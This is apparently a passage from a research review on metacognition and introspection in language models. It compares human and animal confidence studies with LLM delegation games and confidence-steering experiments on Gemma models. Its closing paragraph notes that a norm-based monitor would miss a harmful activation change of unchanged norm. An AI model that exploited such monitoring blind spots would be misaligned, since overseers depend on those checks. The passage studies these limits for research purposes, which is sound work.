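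Nicholson and colleagues, including Carruthers and Williams, then compared two tasks in people, one that closely copied the animal tests and one that asked participants to state their confidence. If both relied on the same self-monitoring, people who did well on one should tend to do well on the other, but the correlation was nearly zero. Autistic adults did as well as others on the animal-style task but worse at stating their confidence. Carruthers and Williams admit that people could still have two separate kinds of metacognition.

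However, *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) reports a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor and control some of their cognitive processes. Some of the evidence comes from tests that, like Hampton's, prevent the option to decline from competing with the answers. Apes and macaques still made sensible choices in these tests, some of which had them bet on an answer after giving it.

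Researchers also changed the rewards. If an animal seeks more information only because no answer attracts it strongly, a better prize should make it answer sooner, but this didn't happen with apes or macaques. In brain studies, monkeys with an impaired area of the prefrontal cortex sometimes behaved as if they didn't know things they did know, so judging a memory seems to be partly separate from having it.

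None of this fully answers Carruthers and Williams, because a monkey could feel uncertain without having any concept of knowledge. Some researchers call this procedural metacognition, and others doubt that it is metacognition at all. But the brain studies make it harder to treat an animal's judgment as a direct product of its memory. Language models are easier to study in this way, since researchers can record and alter every activation.

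### Two accounts of delegating

On a first-order account of the Delegate Game, the model outputs T, the option to delegate to its teammate, whenever every answer letter has a low score. This account is first-order because the model doesn't have to represent its own uncertainty. On a second-order account, the model somehow represents its own chance of being right and compares it with the teammate's record.

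On both accounts, the model will delegate the questions it is unsure of. Their predictions differ if the experimenter reverses the rule and tells the model to keep the questions it would get wrong and delegate the ones it would get right. Suppose the best letter has a strength of 0.97 on one question and 0.40 on another. If the strength of T is 0.45, the model delegates only the second question. If the new instruction raises that strength to 0.98, the model delegates both, and if it lowers it to 0.30, the model delegates neither. No fixed strength makes the model delegate the first and keep the second, so simple competition can't make it follow the new rule, whereas a model that represents its own chances of being right could.

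A reversal wouldn't rule out the kind of first-order account Carruthers and Williams propose. A model could expect a question to end in a wrong answer and use this expectation to follow either rule. To rule out that account, researchers would need a result like those from the brain studies, such as finding a change to the activations that doesn't affect the model's answers but stops it from telling which ones are doubtful. That would suggest that a separate process evaluates the answers.

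The existing experiments provide evidence against only some first-order accounts. Ackerman's decision-only game counts against the simplest one, because the effect generally persisted without competition at the output, but it leaves open a first-order account in which candidate answers compete before the output.

The steering results don't distinguish between the two accounts either, because a vector that changes confidence should change abstention under both. Kumaran and colleagues make no claim about how the network compares its confidence with a threshold, and they allow that confidence may come directly from producing an answer, as in first-order accounts.

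Kumaran's later experiment with Gemma 4 comes closer to separating them, because the model had already answered when he steered its decision to show or withhold the answer. The part of the stated-confidence vector that was unrelated to token probability still affected the decision, which suggests that the decision depends on more than the strength of the evidence for the answer. He didn't try isolating this part in Gemma 3, where the stated-confidence and token-probability vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.80. Removing the shared part would leave √(1 − 0.80²), or 60 percent, of a vector's length, and he thought the remainder would be hard to interpret.

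Even the Gemma 4 result fits both accounts. The vector might change a representation of how good the answer is, or it might just make the model more disposed to keep its answer. That disposition would be a first-order state, because it concerns what to do with the answer. The second explanation is a serious possibility, given the finding that stated confidence tracks commitment better than correctness.

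Kumaran and colleagues found a link between stated confidence and abstention that remained after they accounted for token probability. This resembles what Nicholson and colleagues looked for in people and didn't find. The prompt that offered the chance to abstain didn't show the model its earlier answer, so the link can't come from a shared reaction to seeing that answer. It suggests that the confidence ratings and the decisions to abstain draw on some of the same information. The comparison with people is loose, though, because Nicholson and colleagues compared how well different people did on two tasks, while Kumaran and colleagues compared one model's responses across questions.

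### Whether a functional definition is enough

Many researchers define introspection by what a system can do. Lindsey requires that a model's report be accurate, that it depend causally on the state it describes, and that the model not have inferred it from its own earlier output. Lindsey also requires a metacognitive representation. Ackerman asks whether a model can use its internal states to succeed at a game. Singh and colleagues accept that such researchers are studying functional abilities, but object that a term like "introspective awareness" encourages people to imagine that a model has a dedicated ability to inspect its own hidden states.

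A defender of functional definitions could reply that people may lack such an ability too. Carruthers and Williams think human metacognition is mindreading turned on oneself, which means people work out their own thoughts much as they work out other people's. They point out that metacognition is only weakly accurate and develops late in childhood. They also cite 1970s research that found people are poor at identifying which of their thoughts caused their behaviour. Some philosophers think self-knowledge often involves even less looking inward, since you find out whether you believe it will rain by thinking about the weather rather than about your mind.

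If ordinary self-knowledge works like this, a model that infers its chances of being right from how plausible its candidate answers seem would be judging itself much as people do. Subias and colleagues similarly argue that, because people may use external cues to judge what they know, an animal's use of such cues shouldn't automatically rule out metacognition. Proust (2019) suggests that people are tempted to require second-order representation partly because of the Greek prefix in "metacognition".

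Singh and colleagues accept that self-knowledge can come from inference, but say that this kind is easier to achieve and isn't what makes claims of introspective awareness in language models interesting. They seem right about the more dramatic claims. But if "introspection" means only direct inspection, people may introspect less than they think.

The functional definition also has a drawback. A model's inference counts as introspection only if it starts from something private, such as how strongly candidate answers compete inside the model, because inference from a question's wording gives no privileged access. Ackerman's surface-cue controls and the comparison of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Gemini are attempts to show that the inference does start from something private.

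The choice of definition may matter little to a developer who wants a model to pass difficult questions to a person. The developer can measure how often the model does so without knowing whether it represents its own uncertainty. The mechanism matters more when someone relies on the model's reports in untested conditions. The norm rule would not detect a harmful change to the activations that left their norm the same, and a model that delegates through simple competition would keep handing over its doubtful answers even when told to do the opposite.
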